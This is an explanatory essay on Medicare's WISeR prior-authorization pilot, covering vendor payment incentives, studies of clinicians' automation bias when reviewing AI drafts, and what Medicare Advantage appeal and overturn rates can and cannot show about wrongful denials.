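Medicare's WISeR pilot combines automatic approval, AI tools and required human review of refusals. Since January 2026, it has covered 13 kinds of services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain, implants that stimulate nerves, and skin substitutes for wounds. Medicare had good reason to look at some of these services. According to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026), the health department's inspector general warned that spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years.

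CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the process. A doctor who plans one of these services can send a request to the technology company responsible for the state, directly or through Medicare's usual contractor. If the company approves it, Medicare will generally pay. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, but nobody has to review approvals. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also provide the service anyway, bill Medicare and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay. If the doctor never asks for approval, the claim is reviewed before payment.

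In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS aims for automatic approval "wherever possible" and promises that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", will make any recommendation against coverage. In its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS describes the same safeguard as a clinician's review of a refusal "to confirm" that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. A clinician confirming a refusal may start with the software's answer, instead of starting with the evidence as someone making a recommendation would. Both descriptions could fit the same workflow, but the second leaves much more room for a clinician to sign off without assessing the case.

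### How the vendors earn money

CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request and the refusal stands. For prior authorization, the payment for one refusal is roughly

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × *r* × *q*

where *B* is the average amount Medicare spends on the service in the region, *d* is a discount for refusals that Medicare's contractors would have made anyway, *r* is the company's share, and *q* is an adjustment for the quality of its work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which sued CMS for records, alleges that the share can be as high as 20%, according to Mondaq. If the service costs $1,000, the discount is 3%, the share is 20% and CMS makes no deduction for quality, the company earns 1,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $194. An approval earns it nothing.

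CMS has built in several protections. The company receives only one payment for a patient and service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and it pays for processing each request. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions against Medicare's criteria, reduces payments for inaccuracy or delay, and can remove a company from the program.

Under these rules, a wrongful refusal is unprofitable if the doctor keeps contesting it, but the company keeps its money if the patient gives up and no audit finds the mistake. The payment also gives companies a reason to be cautious about automatic approval. A company that could adjust its approval threshold as EviCore reportedly did would earn more by sending more requests to clinicians, even if every clinician read every file and decided honestly.

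### Early results and the suit for records

Federal and company officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, which drew on an investigation by The Washington Post. The newsletter also reports that in Washington State, 47% of one contractor's decisions through March 30 were approvals. Its publisher campaigns against the program.

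Those rates look very low beside Medicare Advantage, where insurers denied about 7.7% of requests in 2024, according to AcademyHealth (2026). The comparison is unfair, however, because CMS chose services for WISeR that it considered prone to waste, while the Medicare Advantage figure covers every service that needs approval. Doctors new to WISeR may also have sent incomplete requests. A better comparison would use Medicare Advantage's denial rates for the same 13 kinds of services.

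Cohere Health, the company responsible for Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care. Clinicians issue the refusals, so this can be true even if 38% of requests are refused at first.

The program may also be discouraging some requests. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes research by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other services by 19.5%, relative to earlier levels. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary.

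Some of the decline presumably comes from refusals and delays, but doctors may also have stopped asking for approval. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect". When it reviewed heart scans for Vermont's Medicaid program, requests fell by 38% in a little over a year. The company says doctors learn to order fewer inappropriate services, while doctors say the process wears them down. Either way, if a doctor never submits a request, no reviewer sees the patient's case and it isn't counted in any denial rate.

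Complaints about individual decisions have come mainly from hospitals and patients. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, cites a survey in which Washington hospitals said that refusals often did not fit the clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons. It also reports that the program refused a steroid injection for Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old, on March 4 and approved it on March 30, after his doctor appealed. Cantwell opposes WISeR, and the survey covers only 16 hospitals. Unclear reasons could come from a clinician who adopted the software's answer or from one who read the file but explained the decision badly.

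By November 2026, EFF had received about 1,800 pages of the records it sued for, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. EFF says they show that, within the first three months, CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or plans to correct problems. The problems included late responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. In the summer, CMS ordered Virtix Health, the company responsible for Washington, to submit a corrective plan because it had missed deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

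In June, the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar CMS from spending federal money on WISeR, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). A committee vote does not end the program, which was still running in November.

CMS could detect late responses from timestamps alone. To test its assurance about clinicians, it would need to know which requests the software did not automatically approve, what summary or draft the clinician received, and whether the clinician opened the underlying records before refusing a request.

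## Why a reviewer who has the file may still not assess it

A log could record that a WISeR clinician opened a patient's records before refusing a request, but not how carefully the clinician read them or whether they would have noticed a mistake by the software. Researchers study this by giving professionals a machine's answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong ones. Most of the recent experiments involve doctors diagnosing patients or writing to them.

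### Two tests of doctors with flawed drafts and advice

Biro and colleagues (2025), writing in npj Digital Medicine, tested a task that closely resembles signing a drafted denial. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the experiment. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained errors, and the average doctor missed about two-thirds of them. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

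In a survey, 90% of the same doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The experiment shows that a doctor can have both the message and the draft on the screen, be free to change the draft, and still send it with the error in it. It doesn't show whether the doctors would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies themselves.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations, and for the other half, the researchers put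 deliberate errors into three of the six. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second group 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

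These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the bad advice affected only the cases that contained it, the overall gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points in those cases. But part of the gap may be due to good advice helping the first group, and no group worked without AI for comparison. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it.

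Neither experiment isolates why the doctors went along with the errors. There are several possible mechanisms, and they predict different kinds of mistakes.

### Automation bias

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. Dr. Lin would make the first kind if she saw eight weeks of therapy in Ben's notes and still accepted a draft that said he had not completed six weeks. She would make the second if Ana's notes mentioned a warning sign that justified an early scan, and Dr. Lin overlooked it because the software had not flagged it.

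The standard example of commission errors is still a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

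Experience sometimes protects people from accepting a wrong AI result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

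Later mammography research also examined omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that Yan Chen and colleagues published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 examinations without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. For cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those images slightly less.

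False alarms did not have this effect. When the tool marked a spot on a normal mammogram, readers correctly dismissed the case 39% of the time, compared with 21% without AI. A mark gives readers something specific to inspect, which an unmarked image does not, and the tool also displayed a score that may have helped them dismiss weak suspicions.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check independently. Automation bias should therefore lead reviewers to miss plausible errors that are hard to verify, and especially facts that the software never mentioned. They should more easily catch an obvious contradiction between a draft and the first page of a file.

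### Anchoring on the first answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward the first answer they see. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't require any special trust in machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases.

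In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Here too, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. They may have been unusually wary, since the experiment took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm. Still, the two results suggest that a nurse's recommendation could mislead a medical director about as much as a program's would.

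Anchoring probably matters most for questions of degree. If a reviewer starts with a forecast of 17 days, she might decide that Clara needs 19, whereas a reviewer who started with Clara's notes might say 27. Moderate errors probably get through more easily than absurd ones, because an absurd answer prompts reviewers to start again.

People can also abandon a correct answer they have already given. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the system helped on average.

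In 48 of the decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so the questions where CORA's wrong answer seemed well supported may simply have been harder. But the difference is large, and it is worrying for insurance because a drafted denial typically cites a coverage policy. The policy can be genuine and the citation accurate even if the draft has the patient's facts wrong.

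It is less clear how much the order matters. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors used AI for a first opinion and others for a second. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. These results don't rule out anchoring, because anchoring on a correct answer raises a doctor's score.

### Rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Something similar may happen in medicine. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that if software changes the proportion of cancers in a radiologist's reading list, the radiologist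 may subconsciously change how readily they call something suspicious.

An insurer's reviewer rarely sees a wrong draft. Suppose one draft in a hundred is wrong. At the 15 cases an hour that Gail Miller described at EviCore, a doctor would encounter a wrong one about every seven hours. If she signed it, she would probably never learn of the mistake unless the patient appealed and someone told her the result. After months of finding nothing wrong when she checked, it would be natural for her to check less.

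This predicts that a reviewer will catch a smaller share of the errors as the software improves. Take 10,000 drafts and some invented rates:

| | Less accurate software | More accurate software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 30% | 70% |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer catches | 700 | 30 |
| Wrong drafts that go out | 300 | 70 |

Patients as a group are better off with the more accurate software, even though its reviewer is much less vigilant. But the reviewer now contributes little, and the remaining errors probably affect patients whose circumstances are unusual, like Ben's.

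### Time pressure

A reviewer who is short of time has to decide what to leave unchecked. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained overreliance on automation by how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to think about.

Reviewers under time pressure are therefore probably more likely to miss errors that take an extra step to find. Dr. Lin may still notice a wrong age on the first screen, but she is less likely to find therapy notes on page 60 of an attachment or to call Ben's doctor about a missing document.

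*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that clinicians in a simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Miller's quota allowed four minutes for a whole decision. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a reviewer with such a quota could not routinely correct drafts as thoroughly as those clinicians did.

More time would not fully solve the problem. The doctors in Qazi's trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. A short review also does not prove that the reviewer was careless. In the eye-tracking study, the readers' median time was 25 to 34 seconds, depending on how many marks the tool displayed, and reading a mammogram in that time is a real assessment.

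### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

A reviewer who does notice an error may still sign, because correcting it takes too much work.

AI drafts can create this problem even without a quota. Researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing AI replies than writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A doctor who spots a minor flaw then has to choose between taking the time to fix it and sending the reply as it is.

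Suppose Dr. Lin has to decide 15 cases an hour. She can accept a drafted denial with one click, but needs 12 minutes to document why she disagrees, which is the time allotted to three cases. She would presumably still disagree in Ben's case if she found his therapy notes, because the draft is plainly wrong. She might not if she only had doubts about a patient's denial. This time pressure is therefore likely to let small and debatable errors through.

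The workflow affects which patients are harmed when a reviewer doesn't assess the file. If a reviewer can approve a request with one click but must write out the reasons for a denial, as some rules require, the extra work favors approval. Software that drafts the reasons makes denying easier and so removes some of that protection. At naviHealth, coordinators had the authority to approve extra days, but the length-of-stay target reportedly discouraged them from doing so.

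Better training in spotting errors would do little here because the reviewer has already spotted them. An experiment that tests only whether doctors can find errors would also miss this problem.

### When people caught the machine's mistakes

Caseworkers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did considerably better than the doctors in these experiments. A program gives them a risk score to help them decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions from a period when a technical fault made the program display some incorrect scores. The caseworkers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

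The caseworkers had their own information about the family from the call and the county's records, and they weighed the score alongside it. The score was also only a number, not a finished decision with reasons attached. Dr. Lin, by contrast, has never spoken to Ben or his doctor, so if she doesn't read his notes, everything she knows about him comes from the system she is supposed to check. The study was not a randomized experiment, and the caseworkers accepted some wrong scores, but unlike most of the medical experiments, it concerns people doing their actual jobs.

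Independent knowledge may also explain why people are good at correcting some machine-written notes. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking such a note can often compare it with a recording or their own memory of the visit. But the paper also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

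Specialists working in their own field may be harder to mislead. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes an experiment in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images and relied little on AI overall. The tasks also differed, so expertise may be only part of the reason.

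People can also rely on a machine too little. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject find that people tend to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. In Chanda's experiment, physicians who had started with a wrong answer rejected CORA's correct one 36% of the time. A medical director who overrode the software at random would look independent in the statistics without assessing any cases.

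The best evidence that people and AI can work well together at scale comes from Swedish breast screening. Sánchez reviews a randomized trial of 105,934 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%. The researchers found no sign that AI support led to more cancers appearing between screenings. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because the reader can easily check the region the tool marks. When AI offers a complete diagnosis, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it from scratch.

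A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Losses tended to occur where the AI was better than the people, and gains where it was not. This fits the Allegheny result, since a reviewer can improve on software only by having information the software lacks or by judging something more accurately.

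### How far the results apply to an insurer's reviewers

No published field experiment appears to have tested insurers' own reviewers, for example by planting test cases in their ordinary work. The evidence about them is indirect, and an insurer's queue differs from a laboratory in some ways that would make the effects larger and others that would make them smaller.

Errors were probably far more common in the experiments than they are in practice. They made up 22% of the drafted messages, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions in the Dratsch experiment, and half of the recommendations available to the second group in Qazi's trial. People who see that many errors have more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one a day. The participants also knew they were in a study, and none had a daily quota like Miller's or a target like naviHealth's. For these reasons, an insurer's reviewers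 might miss a larger share of errors than the doctors in the experiments did.

On the other hand, mistakes in a simulation hurt nobody. Doctors may take more care when their own names are on the denial and a real patient could lose treatment. An experienced medical director may also know the relevant guideline better than a volunteer knows an invented case. Many insurance questions, such as whether Ben completed six weeks of therapy, are easier to verify than a diagnosis.

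The incentives differ too. A treating doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may see the same patient return in worse condition, and may face a malpractice claim. A medical director seldom meets the patient and often does not learn what happened. The insurer may also save money from a wrong denial, whereas a hospital usually gains little from a missed diagnosis. None of the experiments varied participants' pay, so they can't show how much these incentives matter.

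It would be wrong to apply the two-thirds miss rate from the message experiment to Cigna's PxDx denials, because doctors reportedly signed those without opening the files. The experiments are more relevant to reviewers like EviCore's, who have the file but little time. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying and observing people in such jobs to learn, among other things, how often they override the AI and how often they defer to it.

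## Appeals: why few are made, what reversals show and when skipping review pays

If a reviewer misses a mistake or never looks for one, the patient can still appeal. Whether an insurer saves money by skipping review depends largely on how many patients appeal. Most public statistics on wrong denials also come from appeals, and people often draw conclusions from them that the data don't support.

### What each option costs the insurer

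An insurer that receives a bill for a blood test can pay it, have a doctor review it properly, or have a doctor sign a denial without reading anything. For a claim of price *P*, the expected costs are roughly

paying = *P*

full review = *r* + (1 − *q*)*P*

denial by signature = *s* + *a*(*k* + *oP*)

Here *r* is the cost of a review, *q* is the share of such claims that a real review would deny, *s* is the cost of signing, *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, and *k* is the cost of handling an appeal. The *overturn rate*, *o*, is the share of appealed denials that end in a reversal.

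Two of these values come from ProPublica's investigation of Cigna's PxDx system. Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test cost $350, and Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. The rest are assumptions: *r* = $200, *q* = 0.5, *s* = 0, *k* = $300 and *o* = 0.8. The $200 is plausible because former executives put the cost of processing an ordinary denial at a few hundred dollars. The other assumptions are illustrative.

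| Option | Calculation | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 350 | $350 |
| Full review | 200 + 0.5 × 350 | $375 |
| Denial by signature | 0 + 0.05 × (300 + 0.8 × 350) | $29 |

Full review is the most expensive option, even though the doctor would refuse half the claims, because each review costs $200 and saves an average of only $175. Under these assumptions, a review saves money only when the claim is above $400, so an insurer might pay smaller bills without review.

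Signing costs less than paying unless more than about 60% of patients appeal (350 ÷ 580). The overturn rate matters much less. Signing would cost $32.50 per claim if every appeal succeeded and $15 if none did, so an insurer can lose nearly all its appeals and still spend far less than it would by paying. Ron Howrigon, the former Cigna executive, described the reasoning to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

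An incentive isn't evidence that Cigna acted on it. A denial that saves the insurer money also isn't necessarily wrong, since a careful doctor would have refused half of these claims too. The formula also leaves out fines, lawsuits and lost customers. These would have to cost the insurer an average of $321 per signed denial to cancel the difference between paying a claim and signing a denial. If regulators discovered only one such denial in a hundred, the penalty for each one discovered would have to be about $32,000.

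Cigna's presentation on the nerve test implies a saving of about $135 per denial ($2.4 million ÷ 17,800), although the test cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna may have subtracted the part of the price that patients already paid, or allowed for appeals. Reviewing 17,800 claims at $200 each would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected saving, so the change made financial sense only if each denial cost less than the $135 it saved. In the same presentation, Cigna acknowledged that the change would create a "negative customer experience" and could raise patients' costs.

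### When an employer pays the claims

In many workplace plans, the employer pays the claims and the insurer only administers them, so the price of a claim doesn't enter the insurer's calculation. Paying a $350 claim costs the insurer nothing, reviewing it costs $200, and signing a denial costs 5% of $300, or $15.

An insurer in this position has no direct reason to deny claims. But if the employer expects it to check them, it still has an incentive to skip the review, because signing without one is $185 cheaper. The employer saves the price of the test whenever a denial stands, and may never learn how the insurer decided.

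Cigna told ProPublica that it passed any savings from PxDx on to its clients, but it gave no evidence of how much it saved or passed on. Even an insurer that passes on all its savings may benefit indirectly if lower costs help it keep clients. Some contracts also pay the reviewing company a share of the savings, as Medicare does with the vendors in WISeR, which restores some of the incentive to deny.

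In Medicare Advantage, the insurer has the stronger incentive. The government pays it a fixed monthly amount for each member, however much care the member uses (Medicare Rights Center, *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*), and the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend.

### The inspector general's reports of June 2026

The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) examined how Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay, using prior authorization data for June 2024 from 19 companies. Those companies covered 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in nursing homes and similar settings.

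HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and those treating them appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials they reconsidered.

Working for several insurers, naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers' own staff denied 11% and other contractors 9%. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

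UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them, according to Healthcare Dive. That raises the average, but the other insurers together must still have reversed about 92%, so the high rate isn't limited to one company.

Out of every 100 denials, patients appealed 18, insurers reversed 17, and 83 stood. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay in 2023. At that price, the 83 stays would have cost about $1.3 million. Insurers save less than that, because they often pay for home care or outpatient therapy instead.

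Even patients who win an appeal have to wait for the decision. Patients who appealed waited about six days, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center. Many of them spent that time in a hospital bed.

The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two expensive kinds of care. Insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another.

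These figures cover a single month, more than two years ago. The investigators said their data could not show whether denials were inappropriate, Healthcare Dive reported. They still concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care. The two statements are compatible because a large number of reversals can be good evidence that some denials were wrong without showing how many.

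The investigators also suggested that financial incentives might partly explain the denials. For-profit plans refused 13% of nursing-facility requests and nonprofit plans 8%, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, which gives the view of organizations that care for older people. The difference fits the cost model, but the two kinds of plan may also have different members.

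### Why most denials go unchallenged

Appeal rates vary by type of insurance and by insurer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage members appealed 11.5% of refused requests across all services in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019, and that insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part. The appeal rate ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, patients appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022, and 28.7% of the appeals succeeded.

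Members of HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1% of denials in 2024, according to Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. Likelier, a website that quotes KFF's analysis, reports fewer than 263,000 appeals from about 85 million denied claims, and says insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials. The very low appeal rate is less alarming than it looks because few HealthCare.gov denials concern medical necessity, and people have little reason to appeal some of the others, such as the rejection of a duplicate bill.

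Cigna's figures suggest that the likelihood of an appeal depends heavily on the patient's situation. Members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refused requests, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica described, whereas Cigna expected only one in twenty people to appeal a PxDx denial. A patient waiting for treatment has more at stake than one with a bill for a test, and the doctor or hospital that wants to provide the treatment can help with the appeal.

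Many people don't know they can appeal. In KFF's *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*, 69% of people with denied claims did not know they had appeal rights, and 85% filed no formal appeal. MedCity News (2025) reports that only 40% of consumers think they have a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert. In a Commonwealth Fund survey described by TechTarget, 45% of people who had not challenged a denial said it was because they did not know their rights, 40% because they were not sure whom to contact, and 23% because they had no time. Half of those who did challenge a denial won approval for at least some care.

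The appeals procedure can be hard to follow even for people who know it exists. How to appeal depends partly on whether an insurer or an employer funds the plan, and ProPublica found when it tried to write a guide to appeals that people often don't know which kind they have. Some callers to the Medicare Rights Center's helpline don't know how to begin, and others can't wait for an answer. In nursing-facility cases, the person who has to appeal may be ill, in the hospital or losing their memory.

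Sometimes the bill is too small to be worth months of effort like van Terheyden's. If Cigna's contract with a doctor prohibits charging the patient, the patient has no bill to contest.

Miranda Yaver, who studies health policy at the University of Pittsburgh, argues in *'Rationing by inconvenience'* (2025) that insurers count on customers not to appeal. Cigna's estimate of 5% is evidence that at least one insurer had considered that customers might not appeal, but it does not show that Cigna made appeals difficult on purpose.

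### How many denials were wrong?

The 95% overturn rate covers only the denials that patients appealed. Nobody reconsidered the other 82%, so the rate can't be applied to all denials.

We assume for now that every reversal marks a wrong denial and that every denial the insurer upheld was right. For nursing facilities, 18% of denials were appealed and 95% of those were reversed, so at least 17.1% of all denials were wrong (18% × 95%). The total is 17.1% if all the unappealed denials were right and 99.1% if they were all wrong (17.1% + 82%). The table applies the same arithmetic to the other figures.

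| Requests to Medicare Advantage insurers | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Lowest share of denials that were wrong | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |
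| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |

The ranges are too wide to rank the three kinds of care. The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than twice as high as for long-term acute care hospitals, but the lowest possible shares of wrong denials are similar because patients appealed the hospital denials twice as often. The order reverses when measured against all requests, since insurers denied and then approved about 2% of requests for nursing facilities and about 8% for long-term acute care hospitals.

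The true number depends on who appeals. If patients and doctors mostly contest denials that are clearly wrong, the unappealed denials will be right more often than the appealed ones. If appeals depend mainly on whether a patient has a determined relative or a well-staffed hospital, the unappealed denials may be wrong about as often as the appealed ones.

An earlier report gives some evidence for the lower end of the range. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), experts reviewed denied cases, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 13% of the prior authorization denials were errors, according to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association. That is near the bottom of the range for all services and suggests that people tend to appeal the worst denials. It is weaker evidence about nursing facilities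 in 2024, because the cases were older and covered many kinds of care, and the experts found that errors were especially common in a few areas, including post-acute stays.

The table's assumptions may also not hold. Insurers decide these appeals themselves and may uphold a wrong denial, as Cigna did in van Terheyden's case. In the first six months of Pennsylvania's independent review program, outside reviewers reversed 104 of 194 denials, according to WHYY's *Most U.S. adults don't know they can fight insurance denials*. If insurers upheld some wrong denials, the upper limit would move toward 100%, and the lower limit would fall if some of the denials they reversed were not errors.

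### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials, a new finding that LeadingAge reads as confirming the 90% error rate alleged in the complaint against UnitedHealth. LeadingAge asks why plans are allowed to keep using contractors whose algorithms or AI tools are wrong so often.

Both figures cover only appealed denials. HHS OIG's summary gives no separate appeal rate for naviHealth, but if that rate was also 18%, insurers reversed about 17.5% of all naviHealth's denials. NaviHealth approved 86% of requests, so if every approval was right, it decided at most 14% of requests wrongly. If only the reversed denials were wrong, the figure is about 2.4%.

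The 97% may have nothing to do with nH Predict. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before the month HHS OIG studied. If that is true, the tool played no part in UnitedHealth's share of these denials. The lawsuit also concerns patients whose coverage ended during a stay, and HHS OIG did not count those appeals.

nH Predict forecasts a number of days. To calculate its error rate, someone would have to decide how far a forecast can miss before it counts as an error, and then compare forecasts with the care patients actually needed. An appeal instead tests a decision that a medical director signed, perhaps after disregarding the forecast.

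The tool may still be inaccurate, but appeals can't show how inaccurate. Two senators have asked UnitedHealthcare for figures that may supply some of the missing information. In a letter published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), they asked how many nursing-facility patients received notice that coverage would end, how many appealed, how many won, and how many of those who won then received another notice.

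### Did the appeal bring new evidence?

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says reversals often happen because the doctor's office has finally sent the right documents (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). AHIP also objects that HHS OIG did not separate medical denials from administrative ones, such as those for missing paperwork or a facility outside the network.

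Both points are fair. If Ben's doctor forgot to attach the notes about his eight weeks of physical therapy, Dr. Lin could have read everything she had and reasonably denied the scan. The insurer would reverse the denial when the notes arrived, but that would not show that she had made a mistake. KFF acknowledges that missing documents could explain some reversals.

Missing documents seem unlikely to explain all of the reversals. They could explain UnitedHealth's 99.7% overturn rate only if almost everyone who appealed had qualified for a nursing facility all along and was just missing paperwork. This might happen if hospitals appealed only when they had something to add, but then a phone call before the denial could have spared many patients several days of waiting. The wide variation in overturn rates for rehabilitation also needs further explanation, such as differences in document requirements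 or in the quality of the first reviews.

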